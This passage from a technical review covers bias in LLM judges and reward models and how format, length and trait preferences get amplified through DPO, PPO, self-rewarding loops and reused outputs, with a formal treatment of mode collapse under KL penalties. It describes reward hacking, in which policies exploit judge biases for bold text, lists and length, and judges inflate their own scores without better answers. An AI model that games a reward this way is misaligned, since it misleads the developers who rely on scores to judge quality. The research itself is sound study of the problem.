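Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, avoid this problem by comparing expert, crowdworker and GPT-4 Turbo labels on the same pairs from MultiPref. Another language model marked which answer in each pair had more of a given trait. Their measure, called strength, multiplies the agreement beyond chance between a labeller's choices and those marks by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers. A strength of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that the labeller always picks the answer with more of the trait.

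GPT-4 Turbo's preference for verbosity was about as strong as the crowdworkers', but its preference for structured formatting was noticeably stronger. For verbosity, its preference strength was 0.38, compared with 0.37 for both crowdworkers and 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts. For structured formatting, it was 0.29, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for the crowdworkers and 0.22 and 0.23 for the experts.

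GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, but its preferred answers were only 13% longer (198 words against 175), and the format preferences were weaker. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these aspects first reduced the effect of format on the result. ArmoRM also scores attributes separately, and its results fit this explanation for lists and emojis but not for bold text.

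### Style bias in five later judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tested five judges from four companies. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it is 0 for an indifferent judge and +1 for one that always chooses markdown.

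Two people also judged 30 of these pairs. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with padded answers. A positive number in that column means the judge favoured the longer version.

| Judge | Style bias | Chose markdown on the 30 shared pairs | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
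| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two people | not measured | 57% | not measured |

Four of the five judges had a style bias between +0.40 and +0.76. Position bias, which Soumik measured by showing the judge the same answer twice, was at most 0.04. Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, so these figures are for models that are now more than a year old.

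The human check is small, and one of the two people was Soumik. The two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as if both had chosen at random. The human rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Even at 70%, it would be well below the rates of both Gemini models and Claude, but too close to Llama's 73% to tell which is higher.

Soumik also tested whether more elaborate instructions reduce style bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions also asked for scores on five criteria, the bias was 0.73 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scoring criteria first therefore doesn't reliably weaken format bias. UltraFeedback's result may differ because it computed the winner from the scores, while Soumik's judges gave a separate overall verdict that could differ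 from what their scores implied.

### Length, and the order of the answers

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest measurement of length bias. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries. The target length was a tenth of the article, but many first drafts missed it. Among these drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. A program then returned each draft to the model until its length was within 10% of the target. After that, the average difference was about one word and the longer summary won 57%.

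Most of the longer summaries' advantage therefore disappeared along with the extra words. This doesn't prove that the judges were rewarding length itself, because a dozen extra words can add another fact, and the revisions may have changed the content in other ways.

Soumik tested padding and completeness separately, using two sets of answer pairs. The first set paired an answer with a version that a model had expanded without adding facts. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. The second set paired a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares judges with people on long-form answers, also finds signs that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 lean towards long answers where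 people chose concise ones.

Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of equal-length summaries in both orders and made them pick a winner each time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. The summary next to the article usually had the advantage, whether it came first or second.

This is compatible with Soumik's finding of almost no position bias, because Soumik's judges saw identical answers and could declare a tie, while Zarei's had to choose between different summaries of similar quality. Labelling preference pairs is more like Zarei's task, especially when both answers are fresh samples from one policy.

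On its own, allowing the judge to answer "equal" increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when judges compared the summaries on separate criteria, writing an analysis first and then having the option of "equal". But they chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, mostly because they called the rest equal. A developer who labelled data this way would get more consistent pairs, but far fewer of them.

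### Judges' own text and their relatives' text

A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so a test of self-preference has to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. On deliberately difficult cases, the groupings this rule produced matched human groupings 79.8% of the time.

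Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from the others, in both orders. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs written by two other models, and is the share in which the judge chose an answer designated in advance both times. (Here β is a measure of bias and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

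LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a difference (β) of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a β of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it, and three showed no clear bias. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, consistently chose its own answer in under 1% of pairs and had an equally low baseline, so its near-zero β reflects unstable verdicts rather than fairness.

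Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences for style or length, but it can't do so completely. The designated answers come from all the other models, so on average they have no particular style. A model that writes long answers and favours long answers will still get a positive β. For preference data, it matters little whether a judge favours its own answers as such or only the style and length they happen to have, because either way it rewards answers written like its own.

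Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. But labeling a selection "self" raised its score and labeling it "other" lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Developers can avoid the bias from labels by hiding the source of each answer.

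A judge may favour its own output and that of related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process both images and text score their own and one another's image captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall. All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the judges did on average. Some also favoured captions from related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did with other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues think shared components and overlapping training data are the likely cause. The results may not carry over to longer text, since every caption was a single sentence.

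These biases matter most in datasets like UltraFeedback, where different models answer each prompt and a judge can unfairly favour one of them. In LLM-jp's pairs, the policy wrote both answers, so the judge, gpt-oss-120b, could not favour either for its authorship, though one might still have been closer to the judge's own writing. On Zarei and colleagues' summaries, gpt-oss-120b showed no overall preference for its own text compared with the other judges.

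### When a preference counts as bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from biases. A judge that overlooks a false statement makes an error, because it misjudges the quality of the answer. A judge is biased if changing something irrelevant to the task systematically changes its verdict while the quality of the answer stays the same.

It is hard to decide which features are irrelevant to quality. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so a judge that prefers the list to a paragraph in a paired-edit test may be right. Soumik's results by topic partly support this. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time for mathematics, where structure is useful, but their bias fell to 0 and +0.25, respectively, for creative writing.

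Presentation also predicts human votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous language models. It extended the Bradley–Terry model so that the chance of winning depended on both the language model and the presentation of its answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. After the analysis also accounted for length and language, the figure for bold fell to 11%, and the figure for lists fell from 6.6% to 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and more varied vocabulary with 16.8%.

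These correlations come from real answers, so bold text may have accompanied better content. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. Removing every effect of presentation from a judge's scores could therefore also remove some credit for real quality.

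However, the objection doesn't justify every preference for formatting. One AlpacaEval request asked for the category of a news headline. Two models gave the same answer, "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold, though the bold made it no more useful.

A judge's preference can also be too strong, even when people share it. Suppose that in each pair in a dataset, 57% of people would choose the response with markdown. A judge that always chose markdown would agree with the majority every time, but its labels would greatly exaggerate how strongly people prefer it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% preference corresponds to a score lead of 0.28, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% to about 3.5. A reward model fitted to Gemini's labels would give markdown roughly twelve times the bonus that the human choices support.

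That gap is much larger than the one in MultiPref, where GPT-4 Turbo favored structure only slightly more than people did. The two studies used different judges and different kinds of pairs. MultiPref's answers vary in content, which gives people and judges other reasons to choose, while Soumik's pairs differ only in presentation. When a policy's samples have nearly the same content, they are closer to Soumik's pairs, and a judge's preference for formatting has more influence on the labels.

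Bias is clearest when formatting makes a worse answer win. On a question about the length of a shadow, GPT-4 chose the more rigorous of two correct solutions. After Zhang and colleagues added bold text to the other solution, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often features such as length and attractive formatting overturn correct verdicts in 18 judges. They took pairs of answers with a known human preference and had a model rewrite both, adding a feature to the worse answer and reducing it in the better one. They then calculated the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, length overturned 11% of correct verdicts and formatting 22%. The figures were 31% and 14% for o4-mini, and 41% and 22% for Qwen3-8B.

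Some of these reversals probably reflect instability rather than bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much stronger evidence of bias. However, the test may understate biases that other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini still preferred the better answer. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had damaged the better answer, but also any in which the added feature misled Gemini.

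Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these differences. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, were both right on about 83% of the original pairs. Adding length reversed 16% of Skywork's correct choices and 38% of the other model's, and adding formatting reversed 20% and 35%.

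## How a judge's preference for a format spreads through training

A judge's preference for a format can grow when the judge's labels train a reward model, when that reward model trains a policy, and when the policy's answers are reused as training data. In some kinds of training, though, the preference only persists or fades.

### From labels to the reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested the first step by planting a known bias in clean data. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted all samples that contained the format under study. Then they added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that format, and marked the formatted version as preferred. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and gave it the paired-edit test.

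| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold after adding bold-favouring pairs | Preference for lists after adding list-favouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Adding 0.70% list-favouring pairs to the dataset raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. The same share of bold-favouring pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, about 100 pairs produced most of the effect.

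A few pairs are enough because the two answers in each pair differ only in format. The reward model can fit those labels only by scoring the format itself, and the deletions had removed any examples that might have trained it not to.

A reward model can learn the bias from ordinary data, even though the answers differ in many ways at once, which could dilute it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on unmodified UltraFeedback data, it preferred bold text in 89.0% of tests and lists in 92.5%. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback favour formatting less than its labels in AlpacaEval do. A mild preference in the labels can therefore become a very consistent one in the reward model.

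A judge can prefer a format consistently but only slightly. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so if it adds just 0.01 for lists, the list version could win every paired-edit test. Finding out whether that bonus is large enough to change a policy's behaviour requires training a policy with the reward model.

### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues did this first with offline DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. The experiment used four reward models: one without planted pairs, one biased towards lists, one biased towards bold text, and one biased towards both. All four policies used more bold text and more lists than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even the one whose reward model was trained without planted pairs. Deleting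 formatted examples from the reward model's data was therefore not enough to prevent the drift.

The second experiment compared offline and online training, using reward models with planted biases. It started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which hardly ever used bold text. Offline DPO trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Online DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, with fresh answers from the current policy in each round. The third method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online algorithm that trains directly on the reward model's scores.

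| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Offline DPO amplified both formats, and the online methods amplified them more, although PPO amplified lists only slightly more than offline DPO did. A single online round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as offline training on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding more pairs from a fixed source eventually stops increasing the bias, but that fresh answers let the policy keep exploiting the bias.

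The online runs were also less constrained to stay close to their starting policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Online DPO replaced its reference policy after every round, so the KL penalty started again from zero each time. PPO began with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Some of the extra formatting may come from these looser constraints.

Format bias also appeared without anyone planting it. Zhang and colleagues list two earlier models that developers trained from the same starting model with other reward data. One, trained with online DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

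### Why format changes more easily than content

Training of this kind can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes sometimes. The starting model used lists in 27% of its answers. If five samples per prompt each had an independent 27% chance of containing a list, 79% of prompts would produce at least one answer with a list and at least one without, so the judge could choose between the two formats on most prompts. By contrast, if the policy solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, five samples will include a correct solution only about 5% of the time. The real figure for lists would be lower than 79%, because some prompts call for a list and others don't, but still much higher than 5%.

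A format also carries over from one prompt to another. Training that makes the policy write a recipe as a list will tend to make it do the same for a travel plan, so thousands of preference pairs can push it in the same direction. By contrast, correcting a date in a history answer does little to improve an answer about chemistry.

The same reasoning helps explain why bold text grew so much more in online training. When 0.4% of answers contain bold text, only about 2% of prompts have at least one bold answer among five samples. At 4.2%, roughly the level that online DPO reached after its first round, about 19% do. The reward model therefore had around ten times as many opportunities per prompt to favour bold text in the second round. Offline training doesn't create these extra opportunities, because all its answers come from the starting model.

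Even without training the policy, a biased reward model can shift the format of the output by selecting among answers the policy already produces. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. Increasing the number of candidates raised the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

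The benchmark results are consistent with format having changed more than content. Online DPO tripled the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but mathematics accuracy rose by less than four points and the score on a coding test fell slightly. This is only suggestive, because the answers may have become more helpful in ways that mathematics and coding tests don't measure. But the judge for AlpacaEval 2 is GPT-4, which is also biased toward formatting.

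### Goblins in OpenAI's models

A reward can also spread something as narrow as a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

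The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not say what kind of judge produced this signal. The size of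 the bonus is also unknown, since the 76.2% is a share of datasets and not a measure of how individual outputs were scored.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a paired-edit test. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so the word itself may not have raised the score. The effect on the policy would be much the same, because it learns from whole outputs and the high-scoring ones contained "goblin".

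OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but found that creature words rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without them. For instance, if mentions had quadrupled from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

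The habit then also spread through reused outputs. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

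OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This instruction can hide the habit in one product, but it doesn't change the model's training.

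An odd noun is easy to search for, but a general increase in headings or bullet points would be harder to trace to one reward because both are useful in many answers.

### Models that label their own answers

The feedback loop is most direct when the policy is also the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way. They first fine-tuned it on human-written answers and examples of how to grade. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair for DPO, and the resulting model supplied the answers and grades for the next round.

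On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 9.9% for the fine-tuned model to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, even though the grading instructions reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information".

The model also got better at judging, with its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues preferred the later models by growing margins. Some of the improvement was probably real, but they acknowledge that answer length may have contributed to the results and that they had not established whether reward hacking could occur.

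*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attributes the growth in length to the judge's bias towards long answers. Its remedy treats answers with similar scores as equally good, so it prefers the shortest answer near the top of the score range and rejects the longest one near the bottom. With this rule, the average length on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters over four rounds. Without the rule in the fourth round, it rose to 2,212 characters instead of falling to 2,003. That round needed a strong correction, with the rule treating all answers in the top 40% of the score range as equivalent.

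This follow-up also trained the model's judging by having the model choose the better of two judgements of the same answer. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. Over two rounds, the average score for the original model's answers to a fixed set of prompts rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Those answers had not improved, so a developer who watched only the average score would have mistaken a more generous judge for a better policy. Scores so close to the maximum also leave less room to tell good answers apart.

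Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also found that the preferred and rejected answers became more alike over four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. When the two answers in a pair are nearly identical, DPO's changes to their probabilities largely cancel out and the policy stops learning. Labels for such pairs are also the least reliable.

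To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues took the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its best answer as the preferred one if it scored higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used a similar amount of computation. But if the newer model has acquired a habit, such as writing longer answers, pairing its answers with the original model's will often make the preferred answer the one that shows the habit.

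Answers lengthened more slowly under a simpler method that Wang and colleagues also tested, in which the model imitates those of its own answers that it rated highest. Over four rounds, the average length rose by only 12%, from 1,324 to 1,487 characters. The length-corrected win rate started at 8.7%, rose briefly, and ended at 6.6%, so the slower growth in length did not come with better answers.

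### When the loop amplifies a habit

A judge's preference can have more effect in later rounds even if the judge stays the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO. The more often an answer would beat another from the same source, the more probable IPO makes it.

Suppose a judge prefers a good list to equally good prose 70% of the time. Against a poor answer, it prefers the list 97% of the time and the prose 93%. If 80% of sampled answers are poor and the rest are evenly split between lists and prose, the list wins 89.6% of its comparisons and the prose wins 82.4%. After the policy improves, its samples might be 50% lists, 40% prose and 10% poor answers. The list then wins 62.7% and the prose 44.3%. The list's lead has grown from about 7 points to about 18 because most comparisons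 are now between good answers, where format has more effect on the judge's choice.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preferences with a consistent ranking and certain other properties. They also prove that repeated rounds can become unstable if updates are too aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. The policy can collapse onto a few answers when preferences have a strong consistent ranking, or oscillate when they are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Smaller updates or more samples from outside the current policy can keep training stable. They find similar behaviour with DPO over repeated rounds. For some objectives, however, the choice of samples makes no difference in a single round if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

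Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how often such loops amplify a trait. They gave open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted an increase of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

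When each new model started from the original weights and imitated its predecessor's outputs, the trait usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The increases seen in chat training were also hard to reproduce. In ten repeats with new random seeds, the increase in superstitious optimism never recurred, and the increase in sycophancy recurred five times. When a trait grew, the text often deteriorated, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

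DPO reliably amplified traits when each round continued from the previous round's weights. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one, so each round pushed the model further from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original weights, the amplification mostly disappeared. It remained only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

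This setup imitated a judge that always favours the newest model's answers, rather than using a real one. Most real judges would be less consistent. The datasets were small, and each trait had only 12 test questions. The results are therefore better evidence about which kinds of loop can amplify a habit than about how fast this happens in a commercial model.

A trait can also spread without mode collapse. In the DPO runs, the models at first distributed their probability over a wider range of continuations as the trait grew stronger. The range narrowed only in runs where the text became much less coherent. Loss of variety between samples is therefore an unreliable sign that a trait is spreading.

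Roe and colleagues' results suggest that, in the goblin case, the reward probably made the creature words more common, and imitation of reused outputs probably carried them into later models without increasing them much. The reward may also explain the further rise in GPT-5.5, even though that model never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward that favoured goblins may still have been in use.

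Restarting from the original weights would remove much of this risk, but developers have reasons to keep training the latest model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) cites evidence that further DPO on a fixed dataset gives worse results than a new round with fresh answers and labels. In Zhang and colleagues' online run, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.7% after the first round to 28.3% and then 33.1%, but formatting also increased. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of consecutive DPO rounds and tracking undesirable traits that raters tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

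## Why optimising one reward narrows the range of outputs

A judge's preference can dominate a policy's answers after a single round of training. The objective that developers usually maximise has a known best solution, which at common settings puts almost all of its probability on the kind of answer that scores highest. Training can therefore reduce variety even when it works as intended.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

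For a prompt x, the objective is, as before,

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

averaged over the policy's own answers. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), this is the same as

−β E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The expression inside the last logarithm has a value for every possible answer, but the values don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

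π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, but it cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β).

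In other words, training to the optimum multiplies the original odds by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

### Small reward gaps become near-certainty

In the paired-edit test, GPT-4 Turbo was originally reported to prefer lists 75.75% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of log(0.7575/0.2425), or about 1.14. The table shows how often the optimal policy would write a list if the reward favoured lists over equally good prose by this gap. It covers a reference policy that writes lists half the time and one that writes them 27% of the time, like the starting model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The last column uses the 50% reference policy again, but with a gap of only 0.1.

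| β | Lists, from 50% | Lists, from 27% | Lists, from 50%, with a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 99.999% | 99.997% | 73% |
| 0.01 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 99.995% |

The starting point has a large effect on the optimal policy at β = 1 but almost none at β = 0.1. Counting ties as half a win lowers the preference to 71% but changes the results little. From an even start, the optimal policy would still write lists 86% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

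These figures illustrate the formula and do not measure any trained model. Zhang and colleagues' offline DPO run used β = 0.1 and raised the share of lists only from 27% to 45%. Their reward model's gap for lists may have been smaller than 1.14, and real training usually stops well before the optimum. The formula gives the direction in which training shifts the outputs and the distribution they would have at the optimum.

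*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. In a toy experiment, a policy trained to choose among 100 options settled on the one with the highest reward when β was small. A large β led it to cover more of the good options, but also to choose poor ones more often.

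The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward gives the same optimum as halving β. A reward model trained on very consistent labels will have wide gaps between its scores, so a policy trained against it needs a larger β to keep the same variety of outputs.

The range of outputs can narrow even when the judge is unbiased. If the reward perfectly reflects a 57% human preference for markdown, and the starting model uses markdown half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would use it 94% of the time.

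### Answers with equal rewards keep their old odds

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds are the same as under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is normal in mathematics, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0.

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by algebra 19% of the time and by geometry 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is almost always right, using algebra about 95% of the time and geometry about 5%. Geometry is more likely than before because wrong answers are less likely, but algebra is still 19 times as likely as geometry. Lowering β further would not change that ratio, so geometry remains the rarer method however long training lasts.

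In practice the loss of variety can be worse. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally if the format was right. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. In most runs this was 1, which the model had already picked more often before training.

The formula explains why 2 did not become as likely as 1, but not why a run would stop producing one of the numbers altogether, unless the original odds were already extreme. *Beyond Mode Collapse* suggests that this happens because online methods such as GRPO reinforce the first successful answer they find and then stop exploring. If a few early batches happen to contain more 1s, training makes 1 more likely, and later batches contain even more 1s.

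### Whether a different penalty would help

*Beyond Mode Collapse* traces this behaviour to the type of KL divergence used. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages the log ratio over the policy's answers. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers instead, so the penalty is large when the policy stops producing answers that the reference policy often gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL for preserving variety.

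GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. Reverse KL has a reputation for picking one peak of a distribution and ignoring the others, but they argue that this happens when the model is too simple to fit all the peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit them, so what matters is whether the target has several peaks in the first place. They show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

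where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their old odds, so forward KL doesn't help the geometric solution either.

For unequal rewards, however, the choice of penalty makes a large difference at a given β. In the list example with an even start and β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum still produces prose about 4% of the time, whereas the reverse-KL optimum produces it about once in 88,000 answers. At β = 0.01, the forward-KL figure is still 0.4%. But forward KL also preserves bad answers. If the second answer were poor, with a reward 3 points lower, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.1 would still produce it 1.6% of the time.

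### Rescaling the reward: MARA

The odds formula also shows that two answers with different rewards end up equally likely when the rarer answer's extra reward equals β times the difference between their log probabilities under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with a common option that had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one that had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the policy would switch from the common option to the rarer one as β fell past 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

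Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that this condition holds for all good answers at once. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the one with the highest probability under the reference policy becomes the anchor, z. Every answer y that reaches the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

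and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the algebra example at β = 0.1, the geometric solution would receive a bonus of 0.1 × log 19, or about 0.29, which is just enough to make it as likely as the algebraic one at the optimum.

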